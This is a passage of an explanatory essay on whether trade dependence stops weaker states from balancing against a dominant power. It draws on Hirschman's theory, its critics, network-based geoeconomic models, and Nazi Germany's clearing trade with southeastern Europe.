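# Trade dependence and whether it stops weaker states from balancing against a dominant power

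## What balancing is and how trade could prevent it

In international relations, balancing means opposing a stronger or more threatening state by arming or by allying with others against it. Many weaker states trade heavily with the state they might want to balance against. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that such trade is itself a source of power, because a government whose people make their living by selling to a large neighbour will hesitate to oppose it. Other scholars think that a government facing serious military danger will arm and ally anyway, even if it loses exports as a result. Whether trade prevents balancing matters to a dominant power (a state strong enough for others to have reason to balance against it), which may hope that opening its market will keep its neighbours from opposing it. It matters at least as much to the neighbours, who need to know what they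 might be giving up when they accept access to that market.

### What a weaker state can do

No authority above states protects them from one another. *Grand Strategy*, an explainer for the think tank Defense Priorities (McCallion 2024), gives this as the basic reason states balance against rivals that threaten to become overwhelmingly powerful. Suppose a dominant power has a strength of 10 and each of its three neighbours has a strength of 4. It can beat any one of them, and if it absorbs the first, the second faces a strength of 14. Together the three have 12 and can hold it off. But each would prefer that the other two pay for the weapons and do the fighting, so a shared interest in balancing doesn't guarantee that any of them will do it.

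States can balance internally, by arming, as Britain did against Germany in the late 1930s, or externally, by allying, as France and Russia did against Germany in 1894. Great powers rely much more on arming. Parent and Rosato (2015), in *Balancing in Neorealism*, found that over the past two centuries great powers have consistently armed and copied their rivals' military advances, while typically avoiding alliances. Small states have less choice, since a country of five million people can't match the military of one with a hundred million. Even so, a measure of balancing that counts only treaties will miss a lot of it.

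Bandwagoning means joining the stronger or more threatening power. Estonia did so in September 1939, when it admitted Soviet bases because it saw no way to resist. Italy did so in June 1940, when it declared war on France, which Germany had already beaten. Their motives were very different, and Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, argued that earlier writers had noticed only the first motive. They had defined bandwagoning as giving in to a threat, but in his view states usually do it to gain something they want, and can do it without being threatened. If he is right, trade could matter as a reward as well as a source of fear, since a state might bandwagon in the hope of gaining access to a rich market.

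A neutral state takes neither side, as Switzerland did in both world wars. Neutrality may not remain possible. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist who expects great powers to compete for dominance, argued in *Can China Rise Peacefully?* (The National Interest) that almost every Asian state would have to choose between China and the United States, partly because both would pressure it to choose.

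Hedging means keeping useful ties with rival powers to avoid a firm commitment to either. India, for example, buys Russian weapons while working with the United States, Japan and Australia in a security grouping called the Quad. Kuik (2026), in *Theorizing Hedging*, considers this the most common behaviour of states below great-power rank when the future is uncertain. Haacke and Ciorciari, in *Hedging as risk management*, distinguish hedging, which responds to a risk, from balancing, which responds to a threat. Lim and Cooper want a narrower definition that excludes activities involving no trade-off in a state's security choices. For them, a state hedges when it sends signals that leave the great powers unsure how far it shares their security interests. The narrower definition matters for the study of trade because nearly every country in East Asia trades with both China and the United States.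 If that alone counted as hedging, trade would produce hedging by definition and no evidence could show otherwise.

Alignment is the side a state takes in practice, judged by its treaties, military cooperation, votes and policy. It doesn't require a formal alliance. Israel, for example, is aligned with the United States without a mutual defence treaty.

### Fear of a cutoff

Trade can stop a government from balancing most directly by making it afraid of losing the trade. Suppose a small country sells a tenth of everything it produces to a dominant neighbour, and the neighbour would lose little if those goods stopped arriving. Ending the trade would hurt the small country much more than the neighbour, a situation called asymmetric dependence. Hirschman called the power this gives the neighbour the influence effect.

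The dominant power may never need to make a threat. Ross (2018), in *On the fungibility of economic power*, criticizes the idea that trade determines alignment, but he accepts that smaller states will often accommodate a stronger one rather than test its resolve. He also rejects the common objection that a cutoff would hurt the dominant power too much to be a believable threat. War does far more damage than a trade embargo, and states still fight wars when enough is at stake. Even close allies now take the possibility of economic coercion seriously. Tabatabai and Drennan (2026), in *Understanding Trump's Coercive Foreign Policy*, cite an annual Danish intelligence outlook that described the United States as using its economic power as leverage.

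Deterring a state from doing something new is easier than making it change course. Ross gives the example of Taiwan, whose dependence on the mainland economy may be enough to deter it from declaring independence but not enough to force it to unify. By the same logic, fear of a trade cutoff should be more likely to keep an uncommitted state from joining an alliance than to make an existing member leave one.

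Ross argues that trade gives a dominant power real leverage only if exports to it make up a large share of the weaker state's economy and far exceed exports to the next-largest market. Commentators often point to a country's largest export market, which can be misleading without these comparisons. By Ross's figures, China was Japan's largest market in 2014, but exports to China came to only about 3.6% of Japan's GDP, against about 2.9% for exports to the United States. Japan would have had little reason to risk its American sales to please China.

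Even a large trade share shows only what a country stands to lose at first. Writing about interdependence in the 1970s, the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished sensitivity, the cost a state bears before it adjusts, from vulnerability, the cost that remains afterward. Two countries might each produce $100 billion a year and sell $12 billion of it to the same dominant power, which then closes its market.

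| | Wheat exporter | Exporter of specialised parts |
|---|---|---|
| Sales lost at first | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| Sales to new buyers after two years | $10.8 billion (the whole crop, at a 10% discount) | $3 billion (a quarter of the parts, at the old price) |
| Yearly loss that remains | $1.2 billion | $9 billion |
| Sensitivity | 12% of output | 12% of output |
| Vulnerability | 1.2% of output | 9% of output |

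This excludes what the idle workers could earn in other jobs. Trade statistics would show the two countries as equally dependent, yet the second would suffer far more from a long embargo. Vulnerability is usually the better guide to lasting power, though timing can reverse that. A government with an election in six months may care more about the 12% than about the situation in two years.

Neither number measures how much a country is willing to endure. Hirschman (1978), in *Beyond asymmetry*, criticised his own earlier book on this point. The weaker nation may want its freedom more than the stronger one wants to dominate it. The weaker nation can also focus its diplomacy on one or a few partners, while the stronger one spreads its attention across the world. He concluded that calculations based only on the ability to inflict economic pain would not adequately predict how such relationships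 develop. Two equally vulnerable states could therefore reasonably respond to the same threat in different ways.

### Changed interests at home

Trade could also change what people inside the weaker state want. Exporters, their workers and the regions where they live come to depend on good relations with the dominant power, so they have an interest in preserving those relations. They may lobby against a larger defence budget or an alliance against that power without prompting from abroad. Hirschman called such people a "commercial fifth column".

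Papayoanou, in *Power Ties*, applied this reasoning to great powers. He argued that economic ties create strong domestic interests, which affect how far a leader can mobilise support and resources against a threatening power. This may weaken alliance commitments and reduce defence spending. Extensive trade can therefore make war more likely, because a power that wants to overturn the territorial status quo is more likely to attack if its opponents look half-hearted. Rawi Abdelal and Jonathan Kirshner, whose case studies Ross discusses, went further and argued that commercial groups can lead a small state to redefine its national interest.

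One way to distinguish exporters' influence from fear of a cutoff is to imagine that the dominant power could bind itself never to interrupt trade. A government that had held back only out of fear would then be free to balance. A government that answered to exporters might still refuse, because exporters would still value the relationship and dislike paying for weapons aimed at their best customer.

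It is hard to show that domestic interests delayed balancing. Schweller recounts a dispute about the 1930s in which Robert Kaufman blamed the democratic process for the Western democracies' slow response to Hitler. Stephen Walt, the leading defender of the view that states usually balance, replied that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous before the Munich agreement of 1938 and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939. Schweller found the reply convincing. Trade raises the same difficulty, because a government that arms late may have been held back by its exporters or may not have been sure that it was in danger.

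### Losing the means to arm

A government may be willing to balance but unable to do so. If it buys its fuel, steel or weapons from the dominant power, or pays for them with money it earns there, a cutoff would weaken its army as well as its economy. Hirschman used the term "supply effect" for the way imports strengthen a state, above all for war. A weaker state that depends on trade with its likely enemy for this strength can lose it just when it is needed.

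Trade can also make arming harder while it continues. Rowe (1999), in *World Economic Expansion and National Security in Pre–World War I Europe*, drew on the Stolper-Samuelson theorem, which holds that when a country opens to trade, the owners of its abundant resources gain and the owners of its scarce ones lose. Rowe assumed that the more a resource earns in civilian life, the harder it is for the state to obtain it for defence. In a country with plentiful labour, then, trade raises wages, and the army must pay more for soldiers or accept fewer and worse ones. If the state conscripts instead, young men have more reason to evade service. Where labour is scarce, trade should make soldiers easier to find.

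Britain, which recruited volunteers, is one of Rowe's main examples. It doubled the net pay of army recruits in the second half of the nineteenth century, but army wages still lagged behind civilian ones. Between 1910 and 1913, the army needed 34,000 new soldiers a year but recruited an average of 28,577, about 16% too few. The minimum height for recruits fell from 5 feet 8 inches in 1861 to 5 feet 3 inches by 1914.

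These figures fit Rowe's argument but don't prove it, and he called his evidence preliminary. Civilian wages would probably have risen with industrial growth even if trade had grown more slowly. Rowe was also writing about trade with the whole world, and his argument doesn't depend on one dominant partner. Trade can also make balancing easier, because a country that grows richer from trade can afford more weapons. Trade with a dominant power may therefore pay for defences against it.

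### The view that security comes first

The rival explanation starts from the danger a state faces. In Walt's balance-of-threat theory, as Schweller summarises it, how much one state threatens another depends on its total power, its proximity, its capacity to attack, and how aggressive its intentions appear, but not on trade. The reasoning is that a country can usually earn back lost export income but may never recover lost territory or independence. Ross agrees in the case of small states, arguing that economic dependence on a great power is not enough by itself to determine their alignment.

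Walt tested a related idea, that states choose allies to get economic or military aid, and found little support for it. This is only weak evidence against the trade view, because aid is usually much smaller than trade and fewer people's livelihoods depend on it.

I think the best objection to the security view is that it fits too many outcomes. Walt expects states in general to balance, but very weak states to bandwagon. When a small, trade-dependent country sides with its powerful neighbour, a defender of the theory can therefore attribute this to weakness rather than trade. Other critics focus on leaders rather than states. Steven David argued that Third World leaders balance against whatever most endangers their hold on power, including enemies at home. Jack Levy and Michael Barnett argued that such leaders seek allies partly to get urgently needed economic and military resources. A collapse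 in trade could itself threaten a fragile government's survival, which would make the security and trade explanations harder to separate.

The security view offers a simple explanation for why much trade goes along with little balancing, which is that many states don't feel threatened by the powers they trade with. Walt (2026), in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again*, noted that for about a century American dominance had not led many states to join forces against the United States. He asked whether formerly friendly states were now starting to balance, and said that if so, the Trump administration's conduct would be entirely to blame. On that reading, these states didn't balance earlier because they saw little to fear, and trade isn't needed to explain why.

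### What evidence could decide between them

When trade and military danger grow together, we can't tell which one explains a state's behaviour. Taiwan moved towards better relations with China after 2008. The mainland was by then its largest export market, but China had also deployed as many as 750 short-range missiles across the strait by 2005. Ross calls such a change overdetermined, meaning either cause might have been enough. He makes the same criticism of Hirschman's original case, because Germany was rearming quickly in the 1930s while it became a major customer of its southeastern neighbours.

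More useful evidence would come from states that depended on the same power to a similar degree but aligned differently. If one joined the dominant power and another resisted it, the level of trade couldn't explain the difference. Something else must have outweighed trade's effect, though both states might have resisted more without it. The next step would be to check whether the two states faced different threats, were unequally vulnerable despite similar trade figures, or had different groups in power.

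The second comparison follows a state whose dependence changed while the threat stayed the same. If a country loses its main market in the dominant power for reasons unrelated to alignment, such as a recession there, and soon afterwards begins to arm, then trade was plausibly holding it back. If its defence policy doesn't change, that is evidence against the trade view. The reason for the change in trade matters because governments often trade more with states they already trust, so trade and alignment may be correlated partly because alignment increases trade.

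To approximate an experiment, Ross looked for small states that depended on a great economic power that did not also dominate them militarily. He found no such case in European history. In East Asia he chose Singapore, Malaysia and Australia as of 2014, all of which sold heavily to China while the US Navy dominated the waters around them. These cases are a good test of whether trade alone can pull a state towards its main customer, but a weaker test of whether trade stops balancing, because a state that feels safe has little reason to balance. The informative cases for the second question are those where the danger was serious and the government knew it.

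Even then, alignment alone isn't enough to identify the mechanism. Cabinet papers that discuss an embargo would point to fear of a cutoff. Exporters lobbying against an alliance that ministers wanted would point to domestic interests, and a rearmament programme that stalled for lack of fuel or foreign currency would point to the loss of the means to balance.

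## Hirschman's theory of trade as a source of national power

Albert Hirschman wrote *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* in 1941 and 1942, after escaping from Nazi-occupied Europe. Germany had by then drawn much of southeastern Europe into its trade. Hirschman (1945) argued that Germany had exploited a possibility present in ordinary trade between large and small countries. Any state that can stop trade at its own border has some power over the partners that a stoppage would hurt, whether or not it had political aims when the trade began.

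Adam Smith knew that a country could become politically dependent through trade, but he blamed the trade restrictions of his day, as Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) recount in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*. He expected commerce under free trade to run through so many small channels that nobody would need to worry about losing one. Hirschman thought free trade could just as well leave a small country relying on a single large channel.

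### The supply effect

The supply effect comes from ordinary specialisation. A country that is good at weaving and bad at making steel will end up with more steel if it sells cloth and buys steel abroad. The extra steel makes the country more dangerous if it is preparing for war.

The supply effect lasts only as long as imports keep arriving. A government that relies on it would therefore concentrate on importing the goods its armed forces need and stockpile them before a war. It would also buy from friendly or subject neighbours and try to control the sea routes. The economic historian Barry Eichengreen, writing for interest.co.nz, sees the same behaviour today in countries that stockpile rare earths and shift their trade towards political friends.

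Imports can also help a weaker state arm, so the supply effect alone gives no general reason to expect trade to stop weaker states from balancing. Hirschman expected trade to do so because of the influence effect.

### The influence effect

The influence effect depends on how much a state's partners would suffer if it stopped trading with them. To work this out, Hirschman used Alfred Marshall's definition of the gain from trade. A country's gain is the value of its imports minus the value of what it could have made for itself with the labour and capital that went into its exports.

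Suppose a small country's export workers could produce goods worth $100 million a year for use at home. Instead, they make exports that the country trades to a large neighbour for goods worth $130 million, a gain of $30 million. If the neighbour stops trading and the workers go back to producing for the home market, the country loses that $30 million. The central step in the theory is that the gain from trade and the dependence on trade are the same quantity, so the more the small country gains from trade, the more it has to fear from a cutoff.

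In practice the loss also depends on how quickly the workers can change jobs and whether anyone else will buy what they make. If another country would exchange goods worth $120 million for the same exports, the small country's losses would look like this:

| What the export workers do after the cutoff | Value of goods the country gets | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because they can't yet find other work | $0 | $130 million |
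| Produce for the home market | $100 million | $30 million |
| Export to the other country | $120 million | $10 million |

A threat to stop buying a country's exports is most frightening when it would leave export workers idle for a long time. That is likely if their skills, machines or land suit only one product (an orchard can't grow wheat next year), or if people at home don't consume what they export. The threat is weakest when another buyer is ready to take the goods. The exporters, whom Hirschman called a "commercial fifth column", add to the pressure on the government.

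The large country would also lose, but usually much less relative to its size. Hirschman gave the example of trade that makes up 80% of a small country's exports but only 3% of a large country's imports. If this trade is worth $8 billion, the small country exports $10 billion in total and the large one imports about $267 billion. Suppose that exports equal a quarter of the small country's output and imports equal 15% of the large country's. If ending the trade then costs each country $2 billion a year, the small country loses 5% of its output and the large country about 0.11%, which makes the small country's loss roughly 44 times as large relative to output.

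The 80% and the 3% can still mislead. If the small country exported only 5% of its output, 80% of its exports would be just 4% of its economy. And the 3% might include the large country's entire supply of a metal it needs for aircraft engines, which the small country could threaten to cut off.

### Policies that increase dependence

Hirschman argued that a government wanting as much influence from trade as possible would trade with small countries. A small country that sends most of its exports to one large market will struggle to sell them all elsewhere, while the large country can do without any one small partner. The government would also favour poor countries and those whose workers and capital can't easily move to other uses, since a cutoff would hurt them more and for longer.

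The government would buy goods that have few other buyers, and it could pay more than the world price for them. In the example above, the small country could get $120 million from someone else, so a neighbour that gives it $130 million can threaten it with a permanent loss of only $10 million. If the neighbour raises its offer to $150 million, the threatened loss triples to $30 million. The extra $20 million might be trivial for the neighbour. High prices also encourage production that would be unprofitable at world prices, which makes the small country's exporters even more reliant on the neighbour.

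The neighbour's exports should be hard to replace. For example, a factory full of one country's machines needs that country's spare parts and engineers who know how the machines work. The neighbour would also benefit if the small country didn't develop industries that could use its own raw materials at home. Hirschman found that German trade practice in the 1930s closely fit these principles.

Seeking influence through trade can conflict with the supply effect. Oil and copper are useful in war, but they usually have many buyers, so an exporter can often find another customer. A government that wants both military supplies and obedient suppliers may have to accept less of one to get more of the other.

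Hirschman didn't think good intentions or lower tariffs would remove this power, because it comes from a state's right to interrupt trade. He proposed that states hand part of their sovereignty over trade to an international authority. A small country acting alone could spread its trade among many partners, although it might have to accept worse prices.

### Measuring dependence

To measure how far a country had spread its trade, Hirschman devised an index of concentration. It is the square root of the sum of the squared percentage shares of a country's trading partners:

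index = √(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If a country has ten equal partners, each has a 10% share. The squares of those shares add up to 1,000, and the index is the square root of that sum, 31.6. A country whose three partners have shares of 50%, 25% and 25% gets √(2,500 + 625 + 625), or 61.2. The maximum is 100, when one partner has all the trade. Squaring gives large shares extra weight. If one partner has 80% and four others have 5% each, the index is 80.6, so the four small partners barely affect it. Economists later used the same sum of squares, without the square root, to measure how far a few firms dominate an industry.

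The index does not account for who the buyers are, so it would be the same for a country that sells half its exports to a superpower and one that sells half to a small island. It also leaves out how much of the economy depends on exports and how hard it would be to find new buyers. A high figure is therefore a reason to look more closely at a country, but it is weak evidence that another state controls it.

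Hirschman used a second index to test whether a large country traded by preference with small countries. Suppose a large country supplies 10% of one partner's $900 million in imports and 40% of another's $100 million. Its simple average share is 25%, but its average weighted by the size of each market is only 13%, or $130 million of the partners' combined $1 billion in imports. The simple average is nearly twice as high because the large country has a larger share of the smaller market. If it supplied 13% of each partner's imports, the two averages would be equal and it would show no preference.

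A growing preference for small trading partners is consistent with seeking influence but doesn't prove it. Hirschman wrote that Germany's turn towards central and southeastern Europe began before Hitler took power. Germany was a debtor with a weak currency, and the countries there were in a similar position.

Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, have since built a measure of power based on unequal dependence on imports. By this measure, the United States has less power than the size of its economy would suggest, and China has outsized influence over its partners, according to the Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025).

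### Wagner's objection

Wagner (1988), in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, used bargaining theory to argue that a dominant state can't necessarily get political favours from a weaker state that depends on its market. Even if that market is worth $30 million a year to the weaker state, the dominant state can't simply demand any favour that would cost the weaker one less than that. The two governments also bargain over the terms of their trade, and if the dominant state has already used its stronger position to get better prices, it would have to offer something in return for a political favour.

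In Wagner's model, unequal dependence affects who gets the better economic terms but doesn't determine whether anyone makes a political concession. Suppose that trade creates a total gain of $100 million and that the dominant state has negotiated a $70 million share. It now wants the weaker state to refuse a naval base to a rival. Refusing would cost the weaker state $10 million and would be worth $15 million to the dominant state, so the two can agree on a payment between $10 million and $15 million. If refusal were worth only $8 million to the dominant state, no payment would satisfy both. The results would be the same if the gains from trade were split evenly.

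As Wagner pointed out, Hirschman denied that subsidies were necessary and thought that ordinary trade could produce power without any conscious policy. Some readers had taken him to mean only that Germany bought its influence by paying high prices, a version of the theory that would easily survive the objection.

The objection defeats Hirschman only if dominant states have already used up their bargaining strength on prices, and in ordinary trade they often haven't. Private firms set most prices, and firms in a large country compete with one another for a small country's goods, so they can't bargain as a single buyer. In the standard theory of trade, a very small country that trades freely with a very large one buys and sells at roughly the large country's prices and keeps most of the gain from trade. The large country's government could have taken some of that gain with a tariff. If it hasn't,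 it can still threaten to close the market unless it gets a political concession, which is close to what Hirschman claimed about ordinary trade.

Wagner argued, by contrast, that a large state that sets its tariffs to get the best possible terms cannot use trade for political influence. That seems too strong. A tariff on each tonne of wheat lowers the price that every foreign farmer receives, but the farmers with the lowest costs still make a profit, which they would lose in a complete cutoff. Such a tariff should therefore reduce the large state's political leverage without destroying it. Wagner's argument still supports the useful general prediction that a dominant power that presses its partners hard for better trade terms should find them less willing to make political concessions to keep the trade.

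Leverage can also appear suddenly, after the two sides have settled their ordinary terms. During the Suez crisis of 1956, speculators were attacking the pound and Britain needed American financial support. The United States threatened to withhold it, and the British government agreed to withdraw its troops from the canal. Britain needed the support urgently, so the United States didn't have to offer a better trade deal. Clayton and colleagues use the case to show that the force of a threat depends partly on economic conditions in the target country at that moment.

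Wagner acknowledged that his model assumes both governments know each other's costs and ignores the domestic politics behind their preferences. He also argued that adding more countries would, if anything, weaken the effect of unequal dependence. The objection corrects Hirschman on an important point. Dependence limits what the dominant state can demand, but what it gets depends on how much it has already taken in trade and how much each side cares about the political question.

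### Hirschman's second thoughts

In 1978, Hirschman criticised his own book for ignoring the forces that unequal trade creates against itself. He thought the dependency theorists, who explained the position of poor countries by their unequal ties to rich ones, had made the same mistake. One of these forces, which he called a disparity of attention, arises partly from the difference in trade shares. If a flow of goods makes up 80% of the weaker country's exports but only 3% of the stronger country's imports, the weaker country's ministers think about the relationship constantly, while in the stronger country a few officials may follow it as their superiors deal with something else. The weaker state is therefore likely to work harder to escape its dependence than the stronger one works to preserve it.

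The dominant power's inattention should help a weaker state reduce its dependence more than it helps the state balance openly. A small country can look for new customers, build a port or train engineers for years before anyone important in the larger country notices. Signing a military alliance or admitting foreign troops is much more visible, and may draw the dominant power's close attention.

Hirschman's other point, that some peoples want freedom enough to accept hardship for it, is plausible but easy to misuse. If an observer infers that a nation valued its freedom highly from the fact that it resisted, the explanation can never be proved wrong. It explains resistance only if there is evidence from before the confrontation, such as a public that had already put up with rationing or higher taxes for the sake of independence.

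Wagner noted that these doubts rest on factors outside the bargaining itself. Hirschman still accepted that unequal dependence gives the stronger side an advantage, but gave reasons why other factors might outweigh it. Wagner denied that unequal dependence alone gives any advantage in political matters.

### Network hubs and joint threats

Hirschman studied trade between pairs of countries at a time when, as Eichengreen points out, international financial markets were inactive after falling into disarray in the 1930s. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued in 2019 that states also gain power by controlling the hubs through which many countries' payments and data pass. They called the use of this power weaponized interdependence. A government with authority over a hub can watch the traffic to learn what others are doing or cut a country off.

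Most international trade uses dollars, which pass through banks that the United States regulates, and most banks exchange payment instructions through SWIFT, a Belgian network. GeopolX's *Weaponized Interdependence* describes how Iran could no longer get paid for its oil or pay for imports through normal channels after its banks lost access to SWIFT. Hirschman's indices would have shown hardly any American influence over Iran, because Iran sold almost nothing to the United States. His remedy of spreading trade among more partners would have helped Iran little, because its other customers used the same banks and the same network.

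In *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) built a formal model of such power, which they say owes much to Hirschman. They call a country a hegemon if it can coordinate threats across many economic relationships, its own and those of other countries in its network. In the model, a firm orders goods from suppliers and can keep them without paying in full. No court can force it to pay everything it owes, so suppliers rely on the threat never to deal with it again. The hegemon can make this threat much stronger by arranging for a firm that cheats one supplier to lose the others as well. The model treats governments in the same way.

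Suppose a government wants to borrow from a hegemon. It would gain $10 million by defaulting, and continued access to loans is worth only $6 million to it, so no sensible lender would trust it. But if it also earns $12 million from trade with the hegemon, and defaulting would end that trade too, default would cost it $18 million and the loan would be safe. The loan leaves the government $6 million better off, so the hegemon can ask for political concessions worth almost that much and the government will still accept the loan. Clayton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of official loans to developing countries.

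The target's participation constraint limits what the hegemon can demand, because the target complies only if complying leaves it better off than refusing. Clayton and colleagues show that threats work by making refusal worse, while rewards work by making compliance better. A threat to stop buying is strong when few other buyers exist, so sanctions on Russian oil were less effective once China and India bought it. A threat to stop selling is strong when the target can't find or make a substitute. For example, China has no close substitute for the Dutch company ASML's machines for making advanced chips.

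The participation constraint also helps explain why fear of losing trade may prevent balancing in quiet times but not in dangerous ones. Suppose that trade with a dominant power is worth 5% of a country's output each year, and that its government would sacrifice twenty years' output to avoid conquest. The dominant power demands that the country stay out of a defensive alliance. If staying out raises the yearly risk of conquest by 0.1 percentage points, the added expected loss is 2% of a year's output, and the government should accept. If it raises the risk by a full percentage point, the added expected loss is 20%, and the government should join the alliance and lose the trade. The two choices are equally good when the added risk is 0.25 points. Governments can't estimate such risks this precisely, but even a modest increase in perceived danger could outweigh a large amount of trade.

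In the model, Micro-Power is the greatest private cost the hegemon can impose on a target before the target refuses. Macro-Power is what the resulting actions are worth to the hegemon, including their effects on everyone else. The two can differ greatly. When the United States pressed European firms to stop buying telecommunications equipment from China's Huawei, each firm considered only its own costs. But such equipment is worth more to each user when others use it too, so every firm that gave it up made it less attractive to countries that Washington couldn't pressure directly. An explainer from RIETI, a Japanese research institute, gives a similar example in which Washington might object to a Dutch chip-technology sector because its output indirectly helps China produce its own technology.

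Weaker states may still be better off with a hegemon than without one, since its threats make some useful loans and trade possible. The *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) cites an argument by the political scientist Stephen Krasner that a hegemon can make everyone better off while choosing the improvement that suits it best. A government may therefore welcome its relationship with a hegemon and still have less freedom to oppose it.

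Targets can also prepare for threats. In an extension of their model, Clayton and colleagues let firms choose what to produce before any threat arrives. When firms expect that a hegemon may stop buying or selling, they move some production home, which weakens any later threat. Offers of aid change firms' plans less, because a country that loses aid is no worse off than if it had never received any.

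## Nazi Germany's clearing trade with southeastern Europe and who gained from it

Hirschman built his theory on Germany's trade with southeastern Europe, which grew in the 1930s partly because Germany was running out of gold and foreign currency. Albrecht Ritschl's *Die deutsche Zahlungsbilanz 1936-1941 und das Problem des Devisenmangels vor Kriegsbeginn* reports that the reserves of the Reichsbank, the German central bank, fell from 2,685 million marks at the end of 1930 to 84 million at the end of 1934. Germany also owed foreigners about 19 billion marks in early 1933. Hitler's government wanted to rearm, which required imported metals, oil and rubber.

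In September 1934 Hjalmar Schacht, who ran both the Reichsbank and the economics ministry, introduced the New Plan. Importers now needed official permission to buy anything abroad, and officials favoured countries that would take German goods in return. Germany had also stopped using foreign currency to pay much of the interest on its foreign debts. Accominotti, Albers and colleagues (2024) found that this default led creditor countries, and rival interests within them, to compete for first claim on the foreign currency Germany still earned. In November 1934 Britain signed an agreement that limited British sales in Germany to a proportion of German sales in Britain, which made it harder for unpaid British claims to build up. The farming countries of the southeast mostly accepted payment in marks that they could spend only in Germany.

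The southeastern European states were short of foreign currency too, and neither Britain nor France would buy enough of their crops. Bulgaria's first clearing agreement with Germany, in the spring of 1932, dealt with Bulgarian debts to Germans. *Small State Autonomy in Hierarchical Regimes* (Asenova, 2013) describes a German firm's purchase of Bulgarian tobacco for 50 million leva. Bulgaria had to spend at least a quarter of this on new German goods, and the rest went towards old debts to German exporters. Within a few years, Germany owed money to Bulgaria instead.

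### How a clearing sale worked

A clearing agreement allowed firms to trade without any currency crossing the border. For example, a Bulgarian merchant might sell wheat to a mill in Hamburg for 100,000 marks. The mill pays the marks into Bulgaria's account at the German clearing office in Berlin. The merchant wants leva, which have to come from Bulgarians who buy German goods. A company in Sofia orders German ploughs for 60,000 marks. At the official rate of 32.50 leva to the mark, it pays 1,950,000 leva into an account at the Bulgarian central bank, which passes the money to the wheat merchant. The clearing office in Berlin pays the plough maker out of the mill's marks.

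| | Marks in Bulgaria's account in Berlin | Leva still due to the merchant |
|---|---|---|
| After the wheat sale | 100,000 | 3,250,000 |
| After the plough order | 40,000 | 1,300,000 |
| After another order for 40,000 marks | 0 | 0 |

Until someone in Bulgaria places that last order, Germany has received 40,000 marks' worth of wheat without sending any goods in return, so Bulgaria has in effect made it an interest-free loan. At 5% interest, a year's delay would cost Bulgaria 2,000 marks. It would lose more if German prices rose, because after a 10% rise the balance would buy only what 36,364 marks would have bought before. Bulgaria also couldn't use the marks to buy cotton from America.

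Someone in the exporting country has to bear the cost of this loan. The economic historian Larry Neal, whose 1979 study Asenova discusses, found that governments handled this cost differently. Romania and Yugoslavia made exporters wait until importers had paid in enough money. Yugoslav exporters who couldn't wait could sell their claims at a discount, which reached 15% in November 1935. With fees and lost interest, the real cost was about 30%.

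Bulgaria, Hungary and Greece instead used newly created money to pay exporters before Germany's payments arrived. From February 1937 the Bulgarian central bank bought exporters' marks at 32.50 leva, and the government took over some of those marks and the risk that they would lose value. Neal thought this policy helped the depressed economies recover. But it also removed one reason for exporters to look for customers in other countries, because they no longer had to wait for payment from Germany, which could otherwise take months.

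### Germany's growing share of the region's trade

The table shows Germany's percentage share of each country's exports, then of its imports. The figures come from two sets of statistics that Asenova reproduces, and the first doesn't cover Hungary.

| | 1925–29 average | 1930–34 average | 1936 | 1938, with annexed territory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 26 / 21 | 31 / 28 | 48 / 61 | 63 / 58 |
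| Greece | 21 / 8 | 19 / 11 | 36 / 23 | 43 / 32 |
| Yugoslavia | 9 / 13 | 11 / 17 | 24 / 27 | 50 / 50 |
| Romania | 17 / 22 | 15 / 23 | 21 / 39 | 36 / 48 |
| Hungary | – | – | – | 50 / 48 |

The table's last column exaggerates the change, because Germany annexed Austria in March 1938 and Austria's trade then counted as German. This matters most for Yugoslavia, which had traded heavily with Austria. Germany's share of Yugoslav exports doubled between 1936 and 1938, but German purchases from Yugoslavia rose by only 43%, from 75.2 million to 107.9 million marks. For Bulgaria, another set of figures appears to combine Germany and Austria in every year. Their share of Bulgarian exports rises from 50.5% in 1936 to 58.9% in 1938, about half the increase in the table. The table's 63% probably also includes trade with Czech territory.

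Leaving aside the annexations, Germany's share rose largely because other countries were spending much less than they had in 1929. Germany bought goods worth 516 million marks from these five countries in 1929, 199 million in 1933 and 536 million in 1938. Prices were lower in 1938 than in 1929, so the quantities had grown by more than those sums suggest. The five countries became more dependent on Germany partly because they had fewer alternatives, which in Hirschman's theory matters as much as the size of the trade.

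### The case that Germany exploited its partners

Paul Einzig, a financial journalist writing in 1938, thought Germany used clearing to trap weak countries and exploit them. In his account, Germany took their products without keeping its side of the bargain and resold some of them abroad for hard currency, which undercut its partners in other markets. He also accused it of keeping Hungary and Romania from developing fruit-canning and meat industries so that they would still depend on Germany to buy their raw produce. Frank Child's 1958 study of German exchange control likewise described the system as monopolistic exploitation.

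The blocked balances are the most obvious evidence for this view. A country with idle marks in Berlin had to accept what Germany was willing to deliver, at the price Germany charged, or leave the money unspent. Germany also broke promises to pay in a more useful form. In 1933 Bulgaria negotiated the right to receive 30% of its earnings from exports to Germany in a "free" account, which it could use to buy scarce raw materials such as cotton, rubber and iron. By Asenova's figures, Bulgaria should have had 985 million leva in that account in 1938 but had only 302 million.

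Critics also objected that the official exchange rates overvalued the mark. In Yugoslavia the official rate was at first 17.6 dinars to the mark, but in 1936, after the government allowed private clearing, the mark fetched only about 13 to 14.5. Suppose Germany pays 100 marks for a tonne of Yugoslav wheat and charges 100 marks for a small pump. The farmer receives 1,760 dinars for the wheat at a rate of 17.6, but only 1,400 at a rate of 14. The pump's price in dinars changes by the same amount, so a tonne of wheat buys one pump at either rate.

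The high rate benefits wheat exporters at the expense of people who buy German goods. It also encourages exports and discourages imports, which makes the blocked balance grow. If the rate then falls from 17.6 to 14 dinars per mark, anyone still holding marks loses 20% of their value in dinars. A high price in marks at an overvalued rate is therefore weak evidence that Germany was generous.

### The case that the partners gained

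Neal and the historian Alan Milward rejected the idea that Germany had simply exploited the region in peacetime. Germany paid well for some goods, including Yugoslav lard, which it bought at 7 marks per 100 kilograms above the price of American lard, after tariffs. Charles Kindleberger found that it also paid more than world prices for Bulgarian tobacco and Romanian oil, but very little for some products with few other buyers. The high prices alone therefore don't show who gained overall.

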